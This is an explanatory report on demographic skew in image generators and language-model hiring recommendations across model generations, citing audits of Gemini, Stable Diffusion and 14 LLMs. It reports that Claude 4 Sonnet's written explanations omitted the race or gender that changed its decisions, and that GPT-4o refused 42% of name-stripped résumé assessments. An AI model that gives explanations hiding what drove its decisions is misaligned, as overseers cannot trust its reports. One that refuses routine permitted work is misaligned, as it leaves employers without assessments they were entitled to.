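The pause also excluded Gemini from the most direct test of the first cause Google gave. Wan and colleagues tested whether a general instruction to show diverse people makes pictures of historical groups less accurate. They collected 756 cases, each pairing an event with a group of participants, and had GPT-4o use Wikipedia passages to label the races or genders present. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

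The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for the faces of each group, once with a plain prompt and once with each of two diversity instructions, one of which asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups". A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial categories and two genders. The main accuracy score is the proportion of categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If a historical group was entirely white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven racial categories are correct, so the score is 71%.

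DALL·E 3's score for race fell from 64.9% with the plain prompt to between 56% and 57% with either instruction. Its pictures already contained an average of 1.3 racial groups too many with the plain prompt, and the instructions raised the excess to about two. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other. For gender, one instruction lowered DALL·E 3's score from 78.4% to 69.7%. The published figures for the other instruction are identical to Stable Diffusion's, probably because of a copying error.

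Wan and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a factuality tax. Across the race cases, the instructions made DALL·E 3's pictures more diverse 54.7% of the time, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about a third of all the race cases.

OpenAI's system could also rewrite the plain prompts given to DALL·E 3, so the results for those prompts are not a clean baseline. The classifier may also have mislabelled generated faces and counted groups that no viewer would see. But the results for Stable Diffusion, which the researchers ran themselves, shifted in the same direction. A blanket instruction can therefore produce errors like Gemini's, although the experiment can't establish that Google used one.

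DALL·E 3 avoided this loss when a language model first looked up the group's history in Wikipedia and added the facts to the instruction. Its score for race rose to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction. Google said its tuning lacked a similar safeguard, a way to recognise when images shouldn't show a range of people. For a present-day job, though, a system that looked up the facts might reproduce the workforce's current demographics, which is one of the outcomes that diversity corrections aim to avoid.

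### Counts from before and after

No one seems to have independently counted the occupations in Gemini's pictures from the three weeks in February 2024, and the pause prevented anyone from doing so immediately afterwards. The earliest available figures come from Google's own comparison of its image models.

Across the 140 professions, women's share rose from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36% with Imagen 3, while the share of the lightest skin tones fell from 71% to 59%. These averages give the level but not the slope, because Google did not publish results for each profession. A second Google test, with general prompts about people, suggests that an average can change little while results for individual prompts change a lot. The share of feminine faces rose only from 32.7% to 37.5%, but the share of prompts for which every picture showed the same gender fell from 50% to 15.5%.

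Google also filtered AI-generated pictures out of Imagen 3's training data, partly to keep the model from learning their biases. To the extent that the filter worked, it blocked the most direct way the faulty pictures from February could have influenced Imagen 3. But Google also used Gemini models to write additional captions for the training pictures, and these captions could have passed Gemini's assumptions about people on to Imagen 3.

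Three later audits cover different models and prompts. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) examines images requested for ten roles in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) uses four prompts that don't name an occupation, such as "a person, photorealistic". *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares the apparent race of people in images of 50 occupations with US census data.

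| Audit | Pictures made | Product and prompts | Women | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gisselbaek and colleagues | October 2024 | Gemini with Imagen 3, four hospital executive roles | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Beldagli and colleagues | July–August 2025 | Gemini, ten medical roles | About 30% | Majority across the four services tested |
| Balestrio | January 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image through Google's API, no occupation | 93.7% | 95.9% |
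| Mucher and colleagues | Published November 2026 | Imagen 4 Fast, 50 occupations | Not measured | 20% above census figures |

The prompts and products differ too much between audits to conclude from the table that Google cut the share of women by about two fifths and then tripled it. Results within each audit are more informative.

In the hospital study, men made up 68% of the chief executives in Gemini's images (73.2% in real US hospitals), 53% of chief medical officers (85.7%), 42% of chief financial officers (65.2%) and 38% of chief nursing officers (9.4%). Men's share varied by only 30 percentage points across the four posts in the images, compared with 76 in real hospitals. Gemini showed women in more of the medical and financial posts than they hold and fewer of the nursing posts. Randomly added gender terms would have this effect, but a change in Imagen 3's training might too.

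Beldagli and colleagues found that women made up 39% to 47% of the department heads in Gemini's images and 26% to 35% of the specialists. The two lowest figures were 1% for an "intensive care fellow" and 5% for a "pain fellow". In medicine a fellow is a doctor in advanced training, but in everyday English the word usually means a man, which may explain these two figures better than a stereotype about who does the job. Leaving out those two roles raises Gemini's average from 30% to 36.5%.

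Balestrio's automatic classifier found no Black or Asian people in 1,600 pictures. Any correction for ethnic range that Google still used in the Gemini app was either absent or ineffective on this route. Imagen 4 Fast shows a similar lack of range. Of its roughly 15,000 pictures, including those for prompts about places and surnames, Mucher and colleagues classified only 172 as showing Black people. The share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. They classified race with another Google model, which tended to label as Hispanic some people whom human reviewers saw as white, so the surplus of white people may be larger than reported.

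These results come from specific versions, which Google has continued to replace. It had released another image model by July 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images*).

### The dispute over open prompts

Google argued that Gemini should show a variety of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want every picture to show the same ethnicity. Google admitted the historical errors but still called Gemini's wide range of people "generally a good thing", according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race*. Leaving a model uncorrected is also a choice, since large image collections can contain mostly white people and mostly male doctors.

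Critics objected that Gemini had falsified history and treated requests for white people differently from other requests. Google largely agreed, which left little dispute about prompts that name a group or a historical setting. Raghavan wrote that a prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, and that Google had not wanted to refuse pictures of any group.

People can still disagree about what an image generator should show for a prompt such as "a lawyer". Mucher and colleagues note that about 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether a model should match that share or show a more equal future. They leave the choice to the schools and companies that buy the tools. Baum and Villasenor add that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who live there, even when the prompt names no group. A fixed demographic mix, whether worldwide or American,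 would not do that.

### Political pressure

Public criticism first led developers to add diversity corrections and later targeted those corrections. OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 in 2022 after complaints that it showed builders only as men and flight attendants only as women. Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford University, described developers as playing "whack-a-mole" with whatever attracted the most attention. If that is right, developers are most likely to correct how models depict the occupations in well-known audits, so repeating the same prompts may exaggerate how much a model has changed overall.

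On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Without naming Google, it cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. This explanation is more specific than Google's, which mentioned only "tuning".

The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It does not govern what companies offer the public. The order defines these models as ones that respond in natural language, so a separate image generator seems to fall outside it, even though the order's first example concerns pictures. On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on what documentation agencies should request from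 vendors. Under the order, vendors can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. These disclosures could reveal a diversity instruction to the agency buying the model, but not necessarily to outside auditors.

US law may also limit pressure in the other direction. Mucher and colleagues argue that if a public institution required AI companies to meet demographic targets, it could be compelling speech, which the Constitution permits only in narrow circumstances. They present their audit as a way to measure representation without prescribing a target.

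It remains unclear whether any developer changed the people in its pictures because of the order. Google released its rebuilt feature almost 11 months before the order. Beldagli and colleagues made their pictures in the weeks around the signing, and Balestrio tested a different model in a different way six months later, so their results can't separate an effect of the order from Google's other changes.

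## Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Unlike DALL·E 3 or Gemini, Stable Diffusion can run on a user's own computer, where no server rewrites the prompt without the user's knowledge and a version from 2022 still works as it did at release. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) audited only downloadable models for these reasons. Stable Diffusion's successive versions therefore show how much occupational skew can change without corrections applied by a server.

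### Four versions compared

Gupta and Brown tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL (SDXL) and 3 Medium. Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022, and Stability AI released the other three between December 2022 and June 2024. Gupta and Brown chose ten historically male-dominated and ten historically female-dominated occupations, and put each into five gender-neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a …" and "a headshot of a …". Each version made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000 across the four versions. The researchers kept the settings and the random numbers that start each picture the same throughout. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, labelled the person in each picture as a man or a woman.

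| Version | Men's share of pictures | Average gap between women's share and their US workforce share | Average stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | 29.1 |

The stereotype score is the distance between men's share and 50%, so it runs from 0 for equal shares to 50 for a single gender. Men's share barely differed between the two oldest versions, then rose in SDXL and fell in 3 Medium.

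Almost all of that fall came from the historically female occupations, where men's share dropped from 65.5% to 45.2%. In the historically male ones, it fell by only about 1.5 points, to 95%. Women's share of the teachers and social workers rose from about a fifth in SDXL's pictures to 55% in 3 Medium's. Among pilots, men's share rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions to 98% in 3 Medium. Women hold 9% of US pilot jobs, so the earlier versions slightly overrepresented them and 3 Medium underrepresented them.

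The choice of occupations also affects the ranking. Gupta and Brown give exact figures for programmers, construction workers, firefighters, cleaners and nurses. 3 Medium has the highest average share of men across these five, at 86.8%, although its share across all 20 occupations is the lowest.

### One occupation, two rankings

On average, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium comes closest to the workforce, but version 1.5 has a slightly better stereotype score. The figures for nurses show how the two measures can give different results. Women hold 87% of US nursing jobs.

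| Version | Men among the nurses pictured | Stereotype score | Gap to the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 15 | −22 points |
| 2.1 | 41% | 9 | −28 points |
| SDXL | 40% | 10 | −27 points |
| 3 Medium | 42% | 8 | −29 points |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium ranks best on the stereotype score and 1.5 ranks worst. Ranking the versions by workforce gap reverses the order. In every row, the score and the size of the gap add up to 37, the distance between equal shares and women's actual share of nursing jobs. As long as a model's share lies between these two baselines, moving closer to one takes it further from the other by the same amount.

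Each percentage is based on 100 pictures, which gives a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, so these figures don't show that the depiction of nurses changed.

### An earlier comparison

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, had already compared the first three of these versions, using 50 pictures of each of ten occupations per version. Two classifiers labelled gender, and human annotators reviewed the pictures on which the classifiers disagreed. The study's gender score is the stereotype score divided by 100. It rose from 0.417 in version 1.5 to 0.456 in 2.1 and 0.490 in SDXL, close to the maximum of 0.5. Eight of the ten occupations showed only one gender in SDXL, compared with two in version 1.5.

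Both studies found that the average stereotype score rose with each of these versions. In the earlier study, however, cooks account for about three fifths of the total increase. Men's share of cooks rose from 55.1% to 100%, while most of the other jobs were already so skewed that their scores could hardly rise.

The average score for race changed little, from 0.162 to 0.185 and then to 0.166, but there were large shifts within occupations. The share of taxi drivers who appeared Asian rose from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 68.1% in SDXL. The share of CEOs who appeared white rose from 55.1% to 90.7%, then fell to 59.6%. Wu and colleagues suspected that SDXL's training data contained more stereotyped pictures of Asian people, but Stability AI has not disclosed that data.

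Other methods give different trends. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) measures whether a job's pictures lean towards a male or a female version of the prompt. Across 11 occupations, the male and female scores were 0.56 and 0.44 for version 1.5, and 0.52 and 0.48 for version 2.1, which suggests less skew in the newer model. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that general-purpose models were becoming less biased over time. Its measures cover much more than gender in occupations, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the two Stable Diffusion studies.

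### What changed between versions

Running a model locally rules out hidden prompt rewriting, but not corrections during training. Stability AI changed its training data, though its stated reasons had nothing to do with balancing gender. For version 2, it removed adult content with a filter that "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). It then loosened the filter and trained the model further to make version 2.1. OpenAI found with DALL·E 2 that such a filter can change the balance of men and women, but Stability AI gave no figures by gender.

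The versions also differ in design. Version 2 introduced a new text encoder, the component that converts the prompt into numbers. SDXL's image-generating network has 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor's. According to VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 debuts as Stability AI aims to improve open models*, Stability AI's technology chief, Hanno Basse, said that some model and dataset choices made for a larger model had not suited 3 Medium.

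The model card for version 2.1, as reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Stable Diffusion 2.1* page, acknowledges that image generators can reinforce social biases. But Wu and colleagues found that the release statements did not make clear whether the updates addressed these biases. Gupta and Brown suggest that the uneven changes in 3 Medium resulted from a targeted correction. New data or a new design could also have caused them.

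Stability AI did advertise diversity for the next release, in October 2024. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company promised people with "different skin tones and features" without extensive prompting, but didn't explain how it achieved this. It promised nothing about gender, and all 500 nurses that Vandewiele and colleagues generated with the large version of 3.5 were women.

Men's measured share therefore fell by 11 percentage points between SDXL and 3 Medium with no hosted or announced gender correction. A similar fall in a commercial service would not, on its own, be evidence of debiasing. Gupta and Brown also made 100 pictures of five occupations with OpenAI's hosted GPT-image-1. About 70% showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions on the same occupations. OpenAI's training or hidden prompt editing could explain the difference, as could testing GPT-image-1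 with only one prompt wording.

A feedback loop probably doesn't explain the early changes. Version 2.1 came out only seven weeks after version 1.5, and both were trained on parts of the same public dataset, LAION-5B, so pictures made with version 1.5 are very unlikely to have influenced version 2.1.

### Errors in gender and race labels

The most serious doubt about Gupta and Brown's results is that DeepFace often fails to recognise women as women. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested it on generated faces whose gender they had specified in the prompt. When the prompt gave no other description of the person's character or looks, DeepFace correctly classified 99.6% of the men from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 51.1% of the women. For version 3.5 Medium, the figures were 100% and 76.5%. It did worst on Black women, correctly classifying 32.5% and 58.5%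 of them in the two versions respectively.

These errors make DeepFace undercount women, and the undercount is smaller for the newer model. If women appeared in 40% of the pictures from both versions, DeepFace would report about 21% women for the older version and 31% for the newer one at these error rates, a ten-point improvement with no change in the actual share. The apparent improvement would also be greatest in occupations whose pictures show many women, which is where Gupta and Brown found it.

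Wu and colleagues found only women among the nurses generated by versions 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled their pictures by hand and found no men among 500 SDXL nurses. But DeepFace labelled 40% of Gupta and Brown's SDXL nurses as men. The prompts differed, but mislabelling is a plausible explanation for much of that gap.

One of the two researchers checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Error rates as high as those Doh and colleagues found would probably have produced more than two disagreements. Also, if the nurses were all women and DeepFace had become better at recognising them, the share labelled as men should have fallen in 3 Medium, but it didn't. But 50 pictures spread over 80 combinations of occupation and version are too few to compare versions. Two errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, which is more than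 the difference between SDXL and 3 Medium.

Other tests put DeepFace's accuracy between these extremes. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that DeepFace labelled gender correctly for 92.7% of 1,832 faces from two recent models. FairFace, one of the classifiers used by Wu and colleagues, was right more than 99% of the time. In *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024), DeepFace scored 0.81 for gender on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepFace's accuracy evidently depends on the pictures, so an auditor comparing versions can't assume that its errors cancel out.

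The rise in skew up to SDXL is better supported than the later fall, because Wu and colleagues found the rise with more reliable labels. The hand-labelled pictures from Vandewiele and colleagues show no fall after SDXL. Across five hospital jobs, men made up about 67% of the people shown by SDXL and by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, although 3.5 Large is a different model from 3 Medium.

Race labels are even less reliable. In the study by Wu and colleagues, FairFace and DeepFace agreed on only 55.75% of the pictures, and human annotators reviewed the rest. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace alone when they reported that the share of white people rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in 3 Medium. With such labels, a difference of five points is too small to establish a trend.

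### Job titles, settings and wording

Ambiguous job titles affect the size of the workforce gap more than they affect the comparison between versions. Gupta and Brown found 8% to 20% women among the "cleaners". That is 26 to 38 points below their combined workforce figure of 46%, but the gap shrinks to between 9 and 21 points if the prompt is taken to mean janitors. They also had to use childcare workers as the baseline for "babysitter", which has no official category. Since the same baseline applies to every version, a poor match shifts all the gaps for that job by the same amount and doesn't change how much women's share rose or fell.

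Picture size may affect the comparison between versions. Gupta and Brown generated every Stable Diffusion picture at 512 by 512 pixels, but Stability AI designed SDXL for about 1,024 by 1,024. The smaller size may have affected both SDXL's pictures and DeepFace's labels, so SDXL's high share of men may not reflect normal use.

Gupta and Brown also measured how much men's share varied across the five wordings of each prompt. The average standard deviation was 9.6 percentage points in version 1.5, 12.0 in both 2.1 and SDXL, and 13.3 in 3 Medium. The increase suggests that newer versions depend more on wording, but the figures overstate the effect of wording because they include chance variation. Each wording produced only 20 pictures per occupation, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split occupation and about five for one with 95% men.

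Vandewiele and colleagues made 100 pictures for each wording and found much larger effects from single adjectives. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 94% of "corporate portraits" of paramedics showed men, compared with 21% of "beautiful portraits". In SDXL, men's share of paramedics fell from 82% with no adjective to 20% with "beautiful". Nurses were always women, whatever the adjective. A hosted service that added only a style word to a prompt could therefore change the gender balance of some occupations by far more than the 11-point difference between SDXL and 3 Medium.

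## Hiring recommendations that changed direction between model generations

Bias is easier to measure in language models' hiring recommendations than in generated pictures. An audit of pictures needs a classifier to label the people shown and a baseline that others may dispute. In a hiring test, the researcher chooses the name on each résumé, and the obvious baseline is equal answers for equal qualifications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and concluded that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations. An older OpenAI model favoured White and male applicants, while newer models from several companies favoured Black and female applicants or showed no clear preference.

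### The paired-résumé test

Economists devised the method to study human employers by sending them pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Gao and colleagues followed a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Gao's team took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 complete pairs. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a callback, meaning an invitation to a phone interview. A second set of 48,048 pairs contrasted male and female names of the same race.

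When a model gives both applicants the same answer, the pair adds nothing to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, it accepted only the applicant with the White name 953 times and only the applicant with the Black name 443 times. The gap is the difference between these counts, divided by all pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split roughly evenly, about 698 on each side. McNemar's test, which measures the departure from an even split, gives (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, so the researchers also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points for the gap.

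Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points with a gap of 1.6 points within employers in the field experiment. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an overall gap of 2.1 points from the same experiment, which nearly matches the model's. But GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applications, too many for an employer with only a few interview slots. It rejected about 10% of the applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names. These results don't show how large the gap would be if the model had to reject most applicants.

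### Results for 14 models

Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured White names. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Of the 12 newer models in the gender test, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

The table lists eight of the 14 models. Gaps are in percentage points, and are positive when a model favoured White or male names and negative when it favoured Black or female names. The "yes" rates and the share of pairs with different answers come from the race test.

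| Model | Release date given | "Yes" rate | Race gap | Pairs with different answers | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
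| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |

Across the three OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues present as a sequence, the race gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to −0.14. The first change is far larger than chance would produce, but the second is less certain because the confidence intervals for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini overlap. The return towards zero is clearer on gender, where the gap went from −1.85 to +0.11.

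A gap near zero does not mean that a model ignores names. GPT-5.4 mini gave different answers in 7.4% of the race pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences almost cancelled out. The model may have reacted to particular names in ways unrelated to race, or its answers may vary even for identical requests. Gao and colleagues used the models' least random setting but did not report repeating identical requests, so their counts can't separate these explanations.

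### How far the evidence supports a reversal

The claim about generations depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model the researchers date to 2023, and that date is doubtful. "gpt-3.5-turbo" is an alias that OpenAI can point to different snapshots, or fixed versions, of the model. OpenAI announced in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that it would soon move the alias from a June 2023 snapshot to a January 2024 one. It shut down the March and June 2023 snapshots in September 2024, according to its *Deprecations*. The researchers' date of May 2023 matches the one listed for the alias on OpenRouter, a service they used to access some models.

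If Gao and colleagues ran the alias at about the same time as the models from 2026, they probably tested the January 2024 snapshot. Their oldest model would then be about two months older than Claude 3 Haiku, rather than ten. The contrast between the two models would remain, but it would no longer be between a 2023 model and a 2024 model. Another researcher can't easily check this, because OpenAI scheduled the alias and its snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI also scheduled GPT-4o mini, the second model in the sequence, to shut down on 14 January 2027.

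Other evidence from 2023 doesn't show a uniform preference for White men. Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* reports both positive and negative discrimination by the 2023 model Claude 2.0 in some of the decisions tested. Positive discrimination usually means favouring a historically disadvantaged group, so at least one older model already did this in some decisions. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable race or gender bias in a few models. They object that the audit's résumés differed in more than the name, which makes small effects harder to isolate.

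The models also differ in size and maker. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion. Meta released them four months apart, but the race gap is −3.01 for the smaller model and −0.16 for the larger one. This difference of almost three points is slightly larger than the shift from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o mini, and either size or newer training could explain it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the strength of the reversal may vary with size, so a list sorted by release date partly compares small models with large ones.

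Gao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which makes the comparison fair but leaves open whether another wording would produce the same ranking. They also switched off the hidden reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, so its near-zero gaps may not hold in normal use. For GPT-oss-120b, the "yes" rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same kinds of applicants and jobs. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, but it suggests that something other than the names changed between the two runs.

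Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. On this account, developers first trained models away from the preference for White and male applicants in their data, overshot equal treatment, and then moved back toward it. This explanation fits the OpenAI sequence, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by comparing one model before and after post-training.

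Models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, which could point to a common cause, but the tendency is weak. Across the 13 models with both figures, the correlation between the published race and gender gaps is only about 0.3, and it is close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap in favour of women but no clear race gap, and Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap in favour of Black names but only a modest one for women. The newer models therefore show little sign of a single mechanism that moves both gaps.

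### Other comparisons between versions

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, had 12 model versions from four families score, from 1 to 10, how well a résumé matched a job. They used 400 job-résumé pairs from 40 occupational groups and made 80 variants of each by changing names and colleges. They found no clear gender or racial bias in GPT-3.5-turbo, which conflicts with the result from Gao and colleagues.

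The methods may explain the conflict. Iso and colleagues used a form of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero, so it could miss a small preference that shows up in thousands of yes-or-no answers. Their list of male names also includes Lucía, Juana and Joanna, and their list of female names includes Rodrigo and Benjamin. These errors blur any difference between men and women, which makes a finding of no gender bias less convincing.

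The direction of bias did not change consistently within model families. The first Llama model, from 2023, showed gender bias in about 60% of the occupations, and its scores favoured women, most clearly in occupations with a balanced workforce. It was also barely better than chance at telling suitable résumés from unsuitable ones, so its preferences may be a poor guide to how a usable screening tool would behave. Later Llama models showed almost no gender or racial bias. They included the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whereas the small model from the same generation had the largest race gap in the other audit, which is a further reason to suspect that model size affects bias.

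Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model stayed the same size across three versions, but its gender bias changed direction. In occupations with a balanced workforce, being a woman raised the score by 0.05 points in version 0.1, lowered it by 0.05 in version 0.2 and made almost no difference in version 0.3. These effects are tiny on a ten-point scale, but they show that a bias can change direction without following a long-term trend. An update can also affect one kind of bias and not another. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the share of occupations in which the type of college affected the score rose from 20% to 40%.

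The preference for women also appears with résumés outside the American format. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Women's names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points out of ten. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and not significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women here but had shown no gender gap in the American test, where Llama 3.3 had favoured women. A model's rank in one test therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour with other documents and another scale.

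In the Japanese test, the preference was also about equally strong for finance managers, doctors, nurses and secretaries. If employers followed such scores, women's share would rise in all four jobs, but the gap in their share between male- and female-dominated jobs would change little.

The direction of bias can also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. Gao and colleagues had found that GPT-4o mini favoured women for callbacks. Part of the contradiction comes from the résumés, because the salary study also changed descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman.

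Keita and colleagues ran a further experiment with 300 résumés to separate the effect of the phrases from that of a male name, title and pronouns. With the phrases held constant, the male markers no longer raised GPT-4o mini's pay estimate. The researchers could not test GPT-3.5 in this way because OpenAI had retired it. A DeepSeek model prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter still estimated 1.5% more pay for a man. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for callbacks by 2.1 points. The two studies may have used different DeepSeek versions, but the results suggest that a model could recommend more women for interviews and still estimate lower pay for them.

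### Prompt context and internal edits

Changing the prompt can move the gap more than changing the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate. In a simple setting, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points when the models answered only yes or no.

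In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the race gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.37 points. That prompt also named the firm and the location, so the much larger gap in the other test may be due to the culture description, the anti-discrimination instructions or the different résumés. The two results for this one model differed by more than the range between GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 8B.

When the prompt included details about Meta, asking the models to reason step by step removed the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the largest gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision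 changed with the applicant's race or gender, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned either.

They also tried a correction inside the model. They recorded the numbers the model computes while reading texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged them for each group. The difference between two group averages gives a direction that represents race or gender. During screening, they shifted the model's internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, to make the difference harder for the model to use. In the openly available models they tested, this usually reduced the gaps to below one point and always to below 2.5.

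The edit also worked when a college affiliation, rather than a name, suggested the applicant's race. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that rents a closed model can't make such an edit, but the model's developer could, and an auditor couldn't detect the change from the prompt or the model's name.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested two safeguards that employers can apply themselves. An instruction to disregard name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but this was inevitable because it made the male and female versions identical. Real résumés contain other clues to gender, such as memberships or women's colleges. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests with the names removed. A company that adopted this safeguard could lose many assessments, and an auditor would again have to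 treat refusals as missing data.

### From callbacks to hires

A feedback loop through hiring would need these recommendations to change who works in an occupation. If the audited gaps carried over to real applicants, employers using different models would have shifted callbacks in opposite directions at the same time. GPT-3.5-turbo remained available for years after its successors appeared, so the direction did not reverse on a single date. If employers used GPT-3.5-turbo for 22% of applications and GPT-4o mini for the other 78%, the gaps of +2.12 and −0.61 would cancel out, and overall callback rates for Black and White applicants would be equal. National labour statistics would show no effect, although each model had changed the outcome for some applicants.

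None of these studies observed real employers using the models, and a callback is only an early step in hiring. A recruiter may overrule the model's recommendation, and an applicant may fail the interview or turn down the offer. Recruiters may also follow the recommendation closely, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment on biased advice. Identical résumés isolate the effect of a name, but real applicants usually differ in experience and education, so a name would less often decide between two of them.

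## Who language models imagine in a job, before and after post-training

Gao and colleagues suspected that post-training had reversed the direction of hiring bias, but they did not compare any model before and after it. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison, because most companies release only the finished model. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI is an exception with its OLMo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the third generation's training data and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from every stage of training. Researchers can therefore have each checkpoint write stories about workers and see at which stage the characters' gender changes.

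### Three stages of post-training

A base model has learned from its main body of text and simply continues whatever text it receives. OLMo 3 becomes a model that answers requests in three further stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, using about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers.
2. Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same request and makes the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused OLMo 3's procedure, puts the number of such pairs at about 150,000.
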